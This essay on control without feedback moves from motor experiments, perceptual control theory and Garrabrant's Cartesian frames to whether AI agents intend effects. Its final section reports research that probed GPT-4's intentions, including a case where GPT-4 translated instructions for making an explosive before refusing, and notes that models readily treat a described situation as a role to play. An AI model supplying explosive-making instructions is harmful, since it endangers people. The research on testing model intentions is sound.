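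Miall and colleagues later tested the idea more directly by having Waterman move among nine targets spaced 15 degrees apart, 55 movements at a time, without seeing his hand. His errors built up, and they measured how much of the error at the start of each movement remained at the end. The score is 1 if he makes a movement of the right size from wherever his wrist is, because all of the error remains. It is 0 if his wrist ends up in the same place wherever it began, because none of the error remains.

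Waterman's scores for six intermediate targets averaged 0.95, so nearly all of his starting error remained at the end. His score for one of the six was about 1.5, meaning his final error was about one and a half times his starting error. His scores averaged 0.26 for the two outermost targets, and his score for the central target was also fairly low. Over all nine targets, he averaged 0.75, while seven people with normal sensation averaged 0.33.

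Recordings from his muscles help to explain the difference. To reach an outermost target, Waterman contracted one group of muscles hard and left the opposing group almost idle. Near the end of a joint's range, extra force barely changes where the joint stops. He reached the central target with hardly any muscle activity, and a relaxed wrist lies near the centre. The wrist's structure therefore seems to have given him three positions he could find without looking. To reach any other position accurately, he needed to know where his wrist was starting from. Waterman is one exceptionally practised man, so his results are better evidence of what is possible than of what others with his illness could do.

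### Corrections that people do not notice

People with normal sensation get feedback all the time but often don't notice they are using it. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid each person's hand and showed the line on a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right. People consistently moved their hand the other way, so the line they saw came out straight.

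After each trial, the participants said which way they thought their hand had gone. They greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 misjudged its direction. In a second session they closed their eyes and drew the path they thought their hand had taken, but did no better. According to *Misdirected attentional focus in functional tremor*, healthy volunteers correct for a tilt of up to about 14 degrees without being aware of it.

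Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues doubt that people are this unaware of them in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (2021). They had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick and turned the cursor off course on 79 per cent of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. Participants noticed 67 per cent of these deviations. They also corrected for the ones they didn't notice, and the cursor still ended on the target.

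The participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.63 when they correctly said there had been no deviation and 3.69 when they missed one. The further the cursor had strayed on a trial they missed, the less confident they were. Pereira and colleagues calculated that somebody judging only by the largest visible error would have caught about 42 per cent of the deviations, so the participants must have been using other information as well. People who report noticing nothing may still have some sense that their answer could be wrong.

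In both experiments people could see the line or the cursor throughout and use it to correct their movements. The results therefore show that a person can control one effect by means of another that she misperceives, not that anyone can control an effect without feedback. The people with the tablet kept the line straight by moving their hands in a direction that most of them misjudged, much as Anscombe's pump operator keeps an object level without being able to say what his arm is doing.

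### Controlling what one perceives

The American control theorist William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, thought psychologists had misunderstood control because they studied it from the outside. An engineer who designs a thermostat cares about the temperature of the room, but the thermostat responds only to the temperature at its sensor. If someone holds a match to the sensor, the room will go cold. Powers argued that living things likewise control their inputs, not their outputs. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had drawn a much-copied diagram of a control system with an arrow labelled "output" leading away from it, which Powers thought should be labelled "irrelevant side effects" instead.

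Powers (1989) states his thesis in *Living Control Systems*: "To behave is to control perception." On his account, the nervous system compares a signal from the senses with an internal reference signal, which specifies how things should be. Any difference between the two drives the muscles, which change the world until the difference is almost gone. This explains why people and animals reach the same result by different movements. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on will go left or right to reach it, depending on where the rat is standing.

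Powers's test for what someone is controlling is to guess the quantity, calculate how much a disturbance would change it if the person did nothing, and then apply the disturbance. For example, a sideways force of one kilogram should lift a limp arm hanging straight down to about 30 degrees. The arm of a soldier at attention moves only one degree, so he is probably controlling its position. If he then points at a passing helicopter, his arm drifts upwards over several seconds while still resisting brief pushes. He now controls the angle between his arm and his line of sight by continually resetting the position he holds his arm in. In Strümpell's blindfolded patient, by contrast, the weight of the arm was enough of a disturbance to bring it down.

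The best evidence for Powers's theory comes from its predictions. *Models and their worlds* describes fitting a model of this kind to a person keeping a cursor on a steadily moving target. With the same settings, the model then accurately predicts how the person will move when the target becomes irregular. Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment also fits the theory well, because people kept the line they saw where they wanted it and let their hands go wherever they had to.

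Powers's theory has more trouble with effects that an agent never perceives. Powers claimed that an organism's inputs include "all consequences of its actions that can conceivably matter to the control system". But a father who makes a will cares whether his children inherit, and he will never perceive them inheriting. Powers, who said he was using "inputs" broadly, could reply that the father controls what he does perceive, such as the signatures on the page and his own picture of his children living comfortably. But the father goes to a lawyer because he wants his children to be provided for. If he only wanted to keep that picture in his mind, he could instead persuade himself that he had already made a will.

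One of Powers's own examples supports the same conclusion. A helmsman remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north, so he holds the compass reading a few degrees east of his course. In Powers's sense, he controls the reading. But he chooses that reading because of a course through the water that he can't see, and he would hold a different one if he remembered a different angle between the two norths. Powers is probably right that the helmsman can correct only for what shows up on the compass, but it doesn't follow that he is aiming only at a compass reading.

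Resisting a disturbance doesn't always require sensing it. Miall and colleagues recount an early study of monkeys that had lost all feeling in a limb through surgery. Experimenters pushed the arm off course mid-movement, and the monkeys still reached the target. A later study of two human patients suggested otherwise. Tensed muscles pull a limb back towards one position, as a spring would, so if the monkey result is right, Powers's test can pick out a quantity that the animal isn't sensing.

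Shepherd's (2021) account of control in *The Shape of Agency* leaves more room for unperceived effects. He holds that an agent has control over her behaviour if, in suitable circumstances, it repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans. He mentions the advice that a basketball player should be able to make 80 out of 100 long shots in practice. The shot is a ballistic action, because the player cannot correct the ball once it has left her hand. But she has seen where thousands of earlier shots went, and that feedback gives her control over this one, so a practised player can still score if the lights fail as she lets go.

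A father usually makes few wills and never sees their results, so he has to rely on a lawyer who has seen many estates settled and knows which wordings cause trouble.

### Two bank accounts and one statement

Engineers have precise definitions of controllability and observability, two ideas that this debate conflates. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. He defined it as observable if its starting state can be worked out from its inputs and a finite run of sensor readings. A system can be controllable without being observable. "Observable" has a different meaning in Cartesian frames, a more recent mathematical theory of agents.

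Suppose a woman has two bank accounts, and any payment she makes goes into both of them. The first pays no interest. The second doubles overnight, and so does any overdraft on it. If x1 and x2 are today's balances in thousands of pounds, u is her payment and a dash marks the next day's balance, then

x1' = x1 + u

x2' = 2·x2 + u

She starts with both accounts empty and wants 0 in the first and 1 in the second. On the first day she pays 1 into each account. Overnight the second balance doubles to 2, and she then withdraws 1 from each account, which leaves (0, 1). She can reach any pair of balances (a, b) in two days by paying b − a into each account on the first day and 2a − b on the second.

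She can do this even though each payment adds the same amount to both accounts, because an early payment grows in only one of them. By the end of the second day, a pound paid in on the first day is still one pound in the first account but has become two in the second. A pound paid in on the second day is one pound in each. By mixing early and late payments, she can reach any combination of balances. If neither account paid interest, the two balances would always be equal, so she could never reach (0, 1) and the system would not be controllable.

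Suppose the bank sends her statements for the first account only. The second balance has no influence on the first, so she could collect these statements for years and learn nothing about the second. The system is controllable but not observable. If the bank also added the second balance to the first account each day, she could work out the second balance by subtraction, without a statement for that account.

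As long as she knows exactly where the second balance started, the missing statement doesn't matter. But suppose the account held a forgotten pound, so that it began at 0.001 instead of 0. After two days she has 1.004 where she wanted 1, which is only four pounds out. She then decides to keep the balance at 1. Withdrawing 1 a day ought to be enough, since 1 doubles to 2 and falls back to 1, although the first account goes steadily into debt. But the error also doubles every night, so ten days after she started, the original 0.001 has grown to 1.024, and the balance is more than a thousand pounds off her plan.

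She can't prevent this by choosing her payments more cleverly. Suppose she made the same payments into an otherwise identical account without the forgotten pound. Each payment would change both balances equally, so the gap between them would still double every night. Her statements would also be the same in both cases, so she would have no reason to pay differently. A statement for the second account would let her correct the error. If it showed £1,001 when she wanted £1,000, she could withdraw £1,002 the next day and be back on target. If she withdrew £1,002 without a statement and the balance had really been £999, the error would be double what her usual withdrawal would have left.

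So she can bring the second balance to a figure she never sees, but she can't hold it there, because its errors grow. If the second account halved every night, the forgotten pound would shrink to about a tenth of a penny after ten days, too little to matter. If the bank sent statements only for the second account, a forgotten pound in the first would stay a pound. Waterman's wrist movements showed all three patterns. His errors shrank when he moved to an outermost target, stayed about the same for most of the others, and grew by half for one.

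The postal service is more like the account that halves. If a letter falls into the wrong sack, the next sorter reads the address and puts it into the right one. The woman has no feedback, but the sorters do, and they can correct mistakes she will never hear about. She can control the letter's arrival to the extent that she can choose a good postal service and write a clear address. If she had written the wrong town, sorters doing their job correctly would send the letter there.

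### A lamp in another room

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, two physicists, proved in 2000 that there is a limit to what feedback can add. They measured control by how much it reduces uncertainty about the state of a system. If a lamp is on with probability p, the uncertainty about it in bits is

H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of uncertainty, and a lamp that is certainly off has none. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

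ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_closed is the number of bits of uncertainty that someone removes by acting on information. ΔH_open is the most that anyone could remove by the same kinds of action without information. I is the number of bits of information the person has about the state before she acts. Feedback can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty for each bit of information.

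Suppose the lamp is in another room and is equally likely to be on or off. A woman wants it off, and she has a button that toggles it. If she presses the button without learning anything about the lamp's state, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, so she has removed no uncertainty. She does no better by tossing a coin to decide whether to press.

If she now has a sensor that shows whether the lamp is on but is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she can press the button when it shows "on" and leave it alone when it shows "off". The lamp ends up off unless the sensor was wrong, so it is on with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.1), or about 0.469 bits, so she has removed 0.531 of the original bit. The sensor's reading also gave her 0.531 bits of information about the lamp, so she has done as well as the bound allows. With a sensor that was wrong half the time, she would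 have no information and could remove nothing.

If she instead has a button that switches the lamp off whatever state it is in, she doesn't need the sensor. Pressing it once removes the whole bit of uncertainty without any information about the lamp. This is consistent with the bound, because ΔH_open for this button is already one bit. Waterman had something like this button when he pushed his wrist hard towards one end of its range. When he made a movement of a fixed size, he was closer to having only the reversing button, since where he finished depended on where he began.

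The bound concerns uncertainty, not success. If the woman wants the lamp on but presses the off button, she still removes the whole bit of uncertainty, since the lamp is now certain to be off. If she already knows the lamp is off, she has no uncertainty to remove, and she can turn it on with one press of the reversing button without ever seeing it light. So the bound limits how well a person can deal with what she doesn't know, but not what she can bring about from a known starting point.

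A father who signs a will can do a great deal without feedback, because he usually knows what he owns and who his children are. But he doesn't know what will happen to his property afterwards. If he leaves the house to his daughter and the savings to his son, and the house burns down uninsured, his daughter gets only the land. If he instead leaves each of them half of whatever remains, they will still get equal shares after the fire.

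## A theorem that an agent cannot observe what it controls

A father can provide for a fire he may never hear about by leaving each of his two children half of whatever remains. He could also make his will conditional, so that the children share the savings equally if the house has burned down, and otherwise his daughter gets the house and his son gets the savings. What they receive then depends on whether the house burns down, although he doesn't know whether it will. Kalman's definition of observability doesn't describe what the father can do, because it concerns working out a system's state from readings, and he has none.

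Scott Garrabrant is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. In *Cartesian Frames* (2020), he defines an agent as able to observe a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. He proved that no agent can observe, in this sense, what it controls.

### Options, environments and possible worlds

A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that maps each option a and environment e to a possible world, a·e. If both sets are finite, one can draw the frame as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a possible world in each cell. The agent chooses the row but not the column.

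Several frames can describe the same events. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, who works at DeepMind, gives the example of a sports match. If the agent is a whole team, the environment is the pitch and the other team. If the agent is one player, her teammates belong to the environment too.

An event S is a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it happens. An agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside it:

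S is ensurable if there is an a in A such that a·e ∈ S for every e in E

S is preventable if there is an a in A such that a·e ∉ S for every e in E

S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. Since an event can be any set of worlds, an agent can control remote consequences as well as movements of its body. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) presents this as an advantage, because nobody has to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she utters. Corporealists and materialists could accept the same matrix and still disagree about where her action ends.

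S is observable if the agent can combine any two of its options into a policy that depends on S. For every pair of options a0 and a1, there must be an option a such that

a·e = a0·e whenever a·e ∈ S

a·e = a1·e whenever a·e ∉ S

In other words, the agent must be able to do a0 if S happens and a1 if it doesn't. If even one such policy is missing, S is not observable.

### An umbrella, with and without a forecast

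Suppose a woman has to decide whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

She controls whether she has an umbrella, since she has one in every world in the top row and in no world in the bottom row. She doesn't control the rain, because each row contains a rainy world and a sunny one. She can also ensure some weaker events, such as that she has an umbrella or it rains. But she can't prevent this event, because it may rain even if she leaves the umbrella at home.

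To observe rain, she would need an option that, if it rains, has the same result as carrying the umbrella and, if the sun shines, has the same result as leaving it. Neither of her options does this. She can observe only two trivial events, the one that happens in every world and the one that happens in none.

Now suppose she sees an accurate forecast before she decides. This gives her two more options.

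| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Rain is now observable, because for any two rows, some row matches the first in the rain column and the second in the sun column. She also controls more than before, because she can make sure she has the umbrella exactly when it rains, or exactly when it doesn't. But she still can't control the weather, and she can't observe whether she has an umbrella.

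A frame, unlike Danto's "logical erasure", doesn't pick out any actions as basic. It seems natural to treat carrying the umbrella and leaving it as her basic options, and the other two as policies built from them. But *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that one could equally start from matching the weather and going against it. Carrying the umbrella would then be the complicated policy of matching the weather if it rains and going against it if it doesn't.

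With a perfect sensor, the woman whose toggle button works a lamp in another room could likewise observe the lamp's earlier state and control its later one.

### The proof

The theorem is that if E has at least one member, no event is both controllable and observable. It follows from the lemma that if S is observable, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S.

To prove the lemma, suppose that S is observable but some column e is mixed. Then some option a0 has a0·e outside S, and some option a1 has a1·e inside S. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that gives the same world as a0 if S happens and the same world as a1 if it doesn't. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a0·e, which is outside S. If a·e is not in S, then a·e = a1·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no column is mixed.

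In the umbrella example, the impossible option is for the woman to leave the umbrella at home if she has it with her and to carry it if she doesn't. Shah compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false". No amount of information could make this option possible, so ignorance isn't the reason she lacks it.

To prove the theorem, suppose S is controllable. Then some row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so it contains a world inside S and a world outside it. By the lemma, S isn't observable. The proof needs at least one column, which is why E must have a member.

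The lemma also implies that if an agent can both ensure and observe an event S, the event was bound to happen anyway. Because the agent can ensure S, one row lies entirely inside S, so every column contains a world in S. By the lemma, every column then lies entirely inside S.

The converse of the lemma is false, since some events are neither controllable nor observable. Without a forecast, the rain column still contains only rainy worlds, so the woman can't control rain. She can't observe it either, because she lacks the conditional options.

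In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), a week after introducing the theory, Garrabrant proved the theorem again in a slightly stronger form that also covers frames where both A and E are empty. The post originally included the false claim that when two frames are combined so that the agent can choose which one to play, the agent controls only what it could control in one of the two frames, except in a degenerate case.

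Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments, which can be restated with a lamp and two control panels. Each panel has two buttons, and the effect of one of them depends on the wiring. The first panel's other button always turns the lamp off, and the second panel's always turns it on. Neither panel alone gives control of the lamp, because each lets a person guarantee only one result. Someone who can choose between the panels can guarantee either result, so she controls the lamp. Garrabrant agreed and deleted the claim. He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with what an agent can ensure, for which the corresponding claim is usually true. The theorem's proof doesn't use the deleted claim.

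### Choosing first and seeing afterwards

The theorem concerns what an agent can base a choice on, not what it perceives after choosing. It is therefore consistent with the woman seeing the umbrella in her hand as she walks down the street, and with a painter seeing the wall turn yellow. The woman can't decide whether to take the umbrella on the basis of whether she has taken it, even though she can see it later.

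What she sees later can still affect her next decision. Suppose she has to choose between walking and taking the bus at noon. In a frame that treats her morning and noon decisions as parts of one choice, she controls whether she has the umbrella. Moving the morning's decision into the environment, which Garrabrant calls externalizing, gives a different frame. Its columns are "has the umbrella" and "doesn't have it", and at noon she can walk, take the bus, walk only if she has it or walk only if she doesn't. This matrix has the same form as the one with the forecast. In it, she can observe whether she has the umbrella, but she no longer controls it.

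Shah illustrates the same point with chess. If Alice plays White, her second move can depend on Black's first, but her own first move can't, so Black's first move is not observable to her in a frame for the whole game. It becomes observable once her first move is treated as part of the environment. As the game goes on, she loses control of moves she has already made and can observe more of her opponent's.

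Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post in the series, develops this way of representing an agent that acts repeatedly. Without it, the theory treats pushing a button every day for five years as a single act. The painter's case needs it too. In a frame for the whole job, he may control whether the wall ends up yellow. In a later frame, where his first coat is part of the environment, he can observe that the coat is streaky and choose his next brushstrokes accordingly.

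An agent can observe something in Garrabrant's sense without perceiving it or knowing about it. The fire is observable to the father if, for any two wills, he can write a third that has the effect of the first if there is a fire and of the second if there isn't. This holds even if he dies before the fire breaks out. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has a similar case, in which a meteor may destroy the earth before the woman with the umbrella is born. All her options have the same result if the meteor hits, so every policy that depends on the meteor is trivially available to her. The meteor therefore counts as observable, although she never exists to see it. For the same reason, a bystander with only one option can "observe" everything.

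Whether the father can observe the fire also depends on how much detail the possible worlds include. If they differ only in whether the house burns and what each child receives, he can observe it, because the conditional will has the same results as one simple will after a fire and another if there is none. But if the worlds also differ in the wording of the will, he can't, because no simple will leads to the same world as the conditional one.

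*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which introduces part of the theory to philosophers, explains how to move between such levels of description. In one example, a person decides whether to ask for chocolate. A detailed description distinguishes apples, oranges and chocolate, while a coarser one records only how much she enjoys her snack. If she likes apples and oranges equally, the coarser frame no longer needs separate columns for them.

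### A letter as a matrix

Control in Garrabrant's sense is much more demanding than in Shepherd and Carter's, which allows that a batter controls his hits. An agent lacks Garrabrant's kind of control if things go wrong in even one column. The woman who may never be born controls nothing, because every row includes the world with the meteor, so she can't prevent any event she could ensure. Similarly, someone who mails a letter doesn't control whether it arrives, because an ordinary postal service can lose letters.

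| | The post works | The post fails |
|---|---|---|
| Post the letter | it arrives | it doesn't arrive |
| Keep the letter | it doesn't arrive | it doesn't arrive |

The woman at the postbox can prevent the letter from arriving by keeping it, but she can't ensure that it arrives, so she doesn't control whether it does. She does control this if we assume that the post works and delete the column in which it fails. Garrabrant calls this operation assuming. Anscombe's building director likewise controls what the house is like only on the assumption that his workmen obey him.

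A frame also leaves out beliefs, aims and probabilities, all of which matter to intention. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities as future work. Buying a lottery ticket would have the same matrix as posting the letter, with winning in place of arrival, though winning is far less likely. So the matrix can't show whether the woman intends the letter to arrive or only hopes it will.

But it does show that she can't observe the letter's arrival, even though she only partly controls it. The column in which the post works is mixed, and by the lemma one mixed column is enough. She can't adopt the policy of keeping the letter if it is going to arrive and posting it if it isn't, because if she keeps it, it won't arrive. She may be able to find out beforehand whether the post is working, but her choice doesn't affect that.

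An agent therefore can't wait to see whether an effect occurs before choosing if it has full control over that effect, or if its choice makes a difference to the effect in only some circumstances. Someone who acts to bring about an effect normally supposes that her choice can make such a difference. If she is right, she has to choose without first seeing whether the effect occurs. So a rule that agents can intend only what they observe, in Garrabrant's sense, would rule out intending any effect that depends on their choices.

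## Whether AI agents intend effects they do not observe

An AI agent that manages a factory's supplies finds that a conveyor belt needs replacing. It orders a new one through a tool call to a supplier's system, the system accepts the order, and the task ends. Two days later a van delivers the belt, but nobody tells the agent. If a person had placed the order, we would naturally say that she intended the belt to arrive and didn't intend the van's exhaust fumes, though she perceived neither. We can say the same of the agent only if a system built on a language model can have intentions.

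### The case for intentions and the case against

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) base their case on the parts that surround the model in a "language agent", which also keeps files of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program records each inhabitant's observations in a "memory stream". A language model, GPT-3.5, selects the memories that matter, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

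Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires according to almost all the leading theories of what these are. For example, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner has that disposition. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) adds that the stored sentences count as beliefs, desires or plans because of the roles the program gives them. These arguments are mainly about belief and desire, but they extend easily to intention if Bratman is right that intentions are plans that people fill in and revise.

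Some theories set further requirements for belief and desire. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. On another theory, wanting something to happen requires being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act out of duty without feeling any pleasure, and that we could know visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

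Sceptics think people too readily attribute minds to anything that can hold a conversation. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that a language model contains any beliefs. It also treats a model's statement that it lacks "subjective intentions" as accurate, but suggests that developers trained models to answer this way. If they did, the statement is poor evidence for either side.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more careful argument, which grants for the sake of argument some philosophers' view that a model's words have meaning because the model produces them by mapping its internal states onto the world. Even then, it doesn't follow that the model does the mapping intentionally. This is a good objection to inferring intentions from meaningful text, but the case from Smallville rests on how plans affect conduct. The comparison with photocopiers and printing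 presses, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend and then challenge in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, has the same limitation. It shows that a machine can pass on meaning without having any intentions, but a printing press can't act on a plan, for example by ordering a conveyor belt.

A simple stock-control program might reorder belts whenever fewer than five remain, but few people would say that it intends anything. Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The reordering rule explains everything this program does. It would be much harder to find such a rule for an agent that looks for another supplier when the first has sold out, or asks the night shift whether an old belt would do.

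On this view, using the word "intends" is justified because it helps predict behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to test for beliefs. Researchers ask a model many questions about each of many cases. If the model acts as though it has a belief about each case, a single number per case should be enough to reconstruct its answers fairly well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that such talk is only a useful heuristic and that AI systems are really just mechanisms. But brains are mechanisms too, so being a mechanism can't by itself rule out having intentions.

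A better reason for caution is that the intentions we attribute to a model may not last. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that treating models as having beliefs and goals often helps predict them, but warns that a change of context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A person who intends to visit New York next weekend usually still intends to after a change of subject. A model's aim may last for only one task, but that is long enough for it to place an order with the aim of getting a belt. In this modest sense, we can ask which effects an AI agent intends without settling whether it has a mind.

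### Fixing the outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent that maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that thing.

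To apply this to the ordering agent, take what it did, which was to order the belt, and an alternative, which was to do nothing. Next, choose an outcome and suppose that it will turn out just as it would have if the agent had ordered, whatever the agent actually does. Leave everything else to depend on the agent's choice as before. Then ask whether ordering would still be better than doing nothing. If it wouldn't, the agent ordered the belt in order to affect that outcome:

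EU(order) ≤ EU(do nothing, with the outcome fixed as ordering would have left it)

Suppose the belt is worth 10 to the agent, ordering costs 1, and the agent thinks an order has a 90 per cent chance of arriving. Ordering has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. If delivery is fixed, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting the belt without paying, so doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

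| | Order the belt | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 8 | 0 |
| Delivery fixed | 8 | 9 |
| Exhaust fixed | 8 | 0 |

The agent would stop ordering if the belt would be delivered anyway, so it intends to affect delivery. It would still order if, without its order, a van would make the same journey with no belt and produce the same exhaust. The exhaust is therefore a side effect, even if the agent is certain that the van will produce some.

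None of these calculations includes a delivery notice. Adding one that reaches the agent on Thursday would leave all six numbers the same, unless the agent values the notice itself. An agent might, for example, care only about receiving a message that the task is complete. It would still place the order if the belt were guaranteed without the message, but not if the message were guaranteed. Such an agent fits Powers's claim that behaviour controls perception, but under the test, this is one possible aim among others.

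### Several reasons and several models

An agent may have two reasons for acting, either of which would be enough. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill the other. He would therefore seem to intend neither death if we fixed only one at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition lets us fix both deaths together, provided that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough to change his choice. This condition excludes side effects. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, fixing that death alone would remove his reason to plant the bomb, so Sibella's death wouldn't count as intended.

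The results also depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose the agent could have bought an identical belt from a more expensive supplier, equally likely to deliver, at a cost of 2. Relative to that alternative, holding delivery fixed doesn't change the agent's preference for the cheaper supplier. The test then identifies saving money as the agent's aim and takes delivery as given. This seems a reasonable explanation of why the agent chose that supplier, but not of why it ordered a belt.

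Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which variables we use. If we described the van's journey, its exhaust and the delivery with one variable, we couldn't hold the exhaust fixed without also fixing the delivery, and the exhaust would seem to be intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face this problem with a runaway trolley that will stop before reaching five people only if it hits a man on a side track. If being hit and dying are separate variables, someone who diverts the trolley intends the man to be hit but not to die. If there is only a variable for his death, she intends his death. They think the model with only one variable suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Exhaust and delivery are easier to separate, because the supplier could use an electric van.

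So far the definition identifies only what an agent intends to affect. A surgeon performing a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends to bring about whichever possible result it values most. In the ordering case this is the belt's arrival, and in the surgeon's case it is the patient's survival. They admit that when success is unlikely, as with a lottery ticket, we would usually say that someone hopes to succeed, not that she intends to. So their definition captures what Bratman would call aiming at an effect, but not the commitment he thinks an intention involves.

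### Outcomes the agent can influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because the best possible result may be one the agent can't influence. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and aims to maximise viewing. It gets the most viewing from people who fall asleep with the app running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under that definition, the algorithm intends the viewing it gets from sleepers and not the viewing it gets by showing people addictive videos, when the reverse is true.

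Ward and colleagues solve this by fixing an outcome only in some of the circumstances that might arise, and in no more of them than needed to make an alternative at least as good. In the ordering example, fixing delivery in the circumstances where the carrier does its job is enough, so the agent intends delivery in those circumstances and doesn't intend the belt to go missing in the others. The recommender doesn't intend a sleeping viewer's app to stay on, because the app would have stayed on whatever the algorithm recommended.

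The definition depends on the agent's own picture of what causes what. Ward and colleagues draw this picture as a graph, in which some arrows show causal influence and others run into a decision from whatever the agent can see before making it. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in this picture. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the outcome, to something the agent values. Such a path runs from the order through the delivery to a working conveyor. Another arrow runs from the order to the exhaust, but none leads from the exhaust to anything the agent values.

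These graphs contain no loops, so if an outcome lies on a path from a decision, the agent can't see it before making that decision. This agrees with Garrabrant's theorem, though here it follows directly from the structure of the graphs. The definition also doesn't require the agent to observe the outcome afterwards.

### Trying the test on real systems

Nobody can directly check what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, in which a tester fixes an outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for its goals, even when a tester fixes outcomes in this way, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

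One of their demonstrations uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on the normal levels and then put the coin in front of it. The agent kept running to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end when a coin lay in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

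Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get emergency help.

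In another demonstration, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it approved, but if he had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get him to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once he had. It thus seemed to intend both the means, his saying "monkey", and the end, his saying "banana".

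In another case, the test gave the implausible result that GPT-4 had intended to teach a user to make an explosive. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making it, but refused when the user added that he already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that the extra words made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than fix the outcome that the user knew how to make the explosive.

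This problem affects the other demonstrations too, since models respond to many features of a prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points in tasks about moves on a grid. At each point, they added a sentence endorsing the model's second choice of move, one endorsing its first choice, or a neutral one of similar form. The weaker the model's preference for the move it would eventually make, the more the sentence endorsing its second choice affected it (rank correlation −0.42). None of the sentences guaranteed an outcome, so this doesn't repeat Ward and colleagues' test, but it shows why their test needs controls such as the apple.

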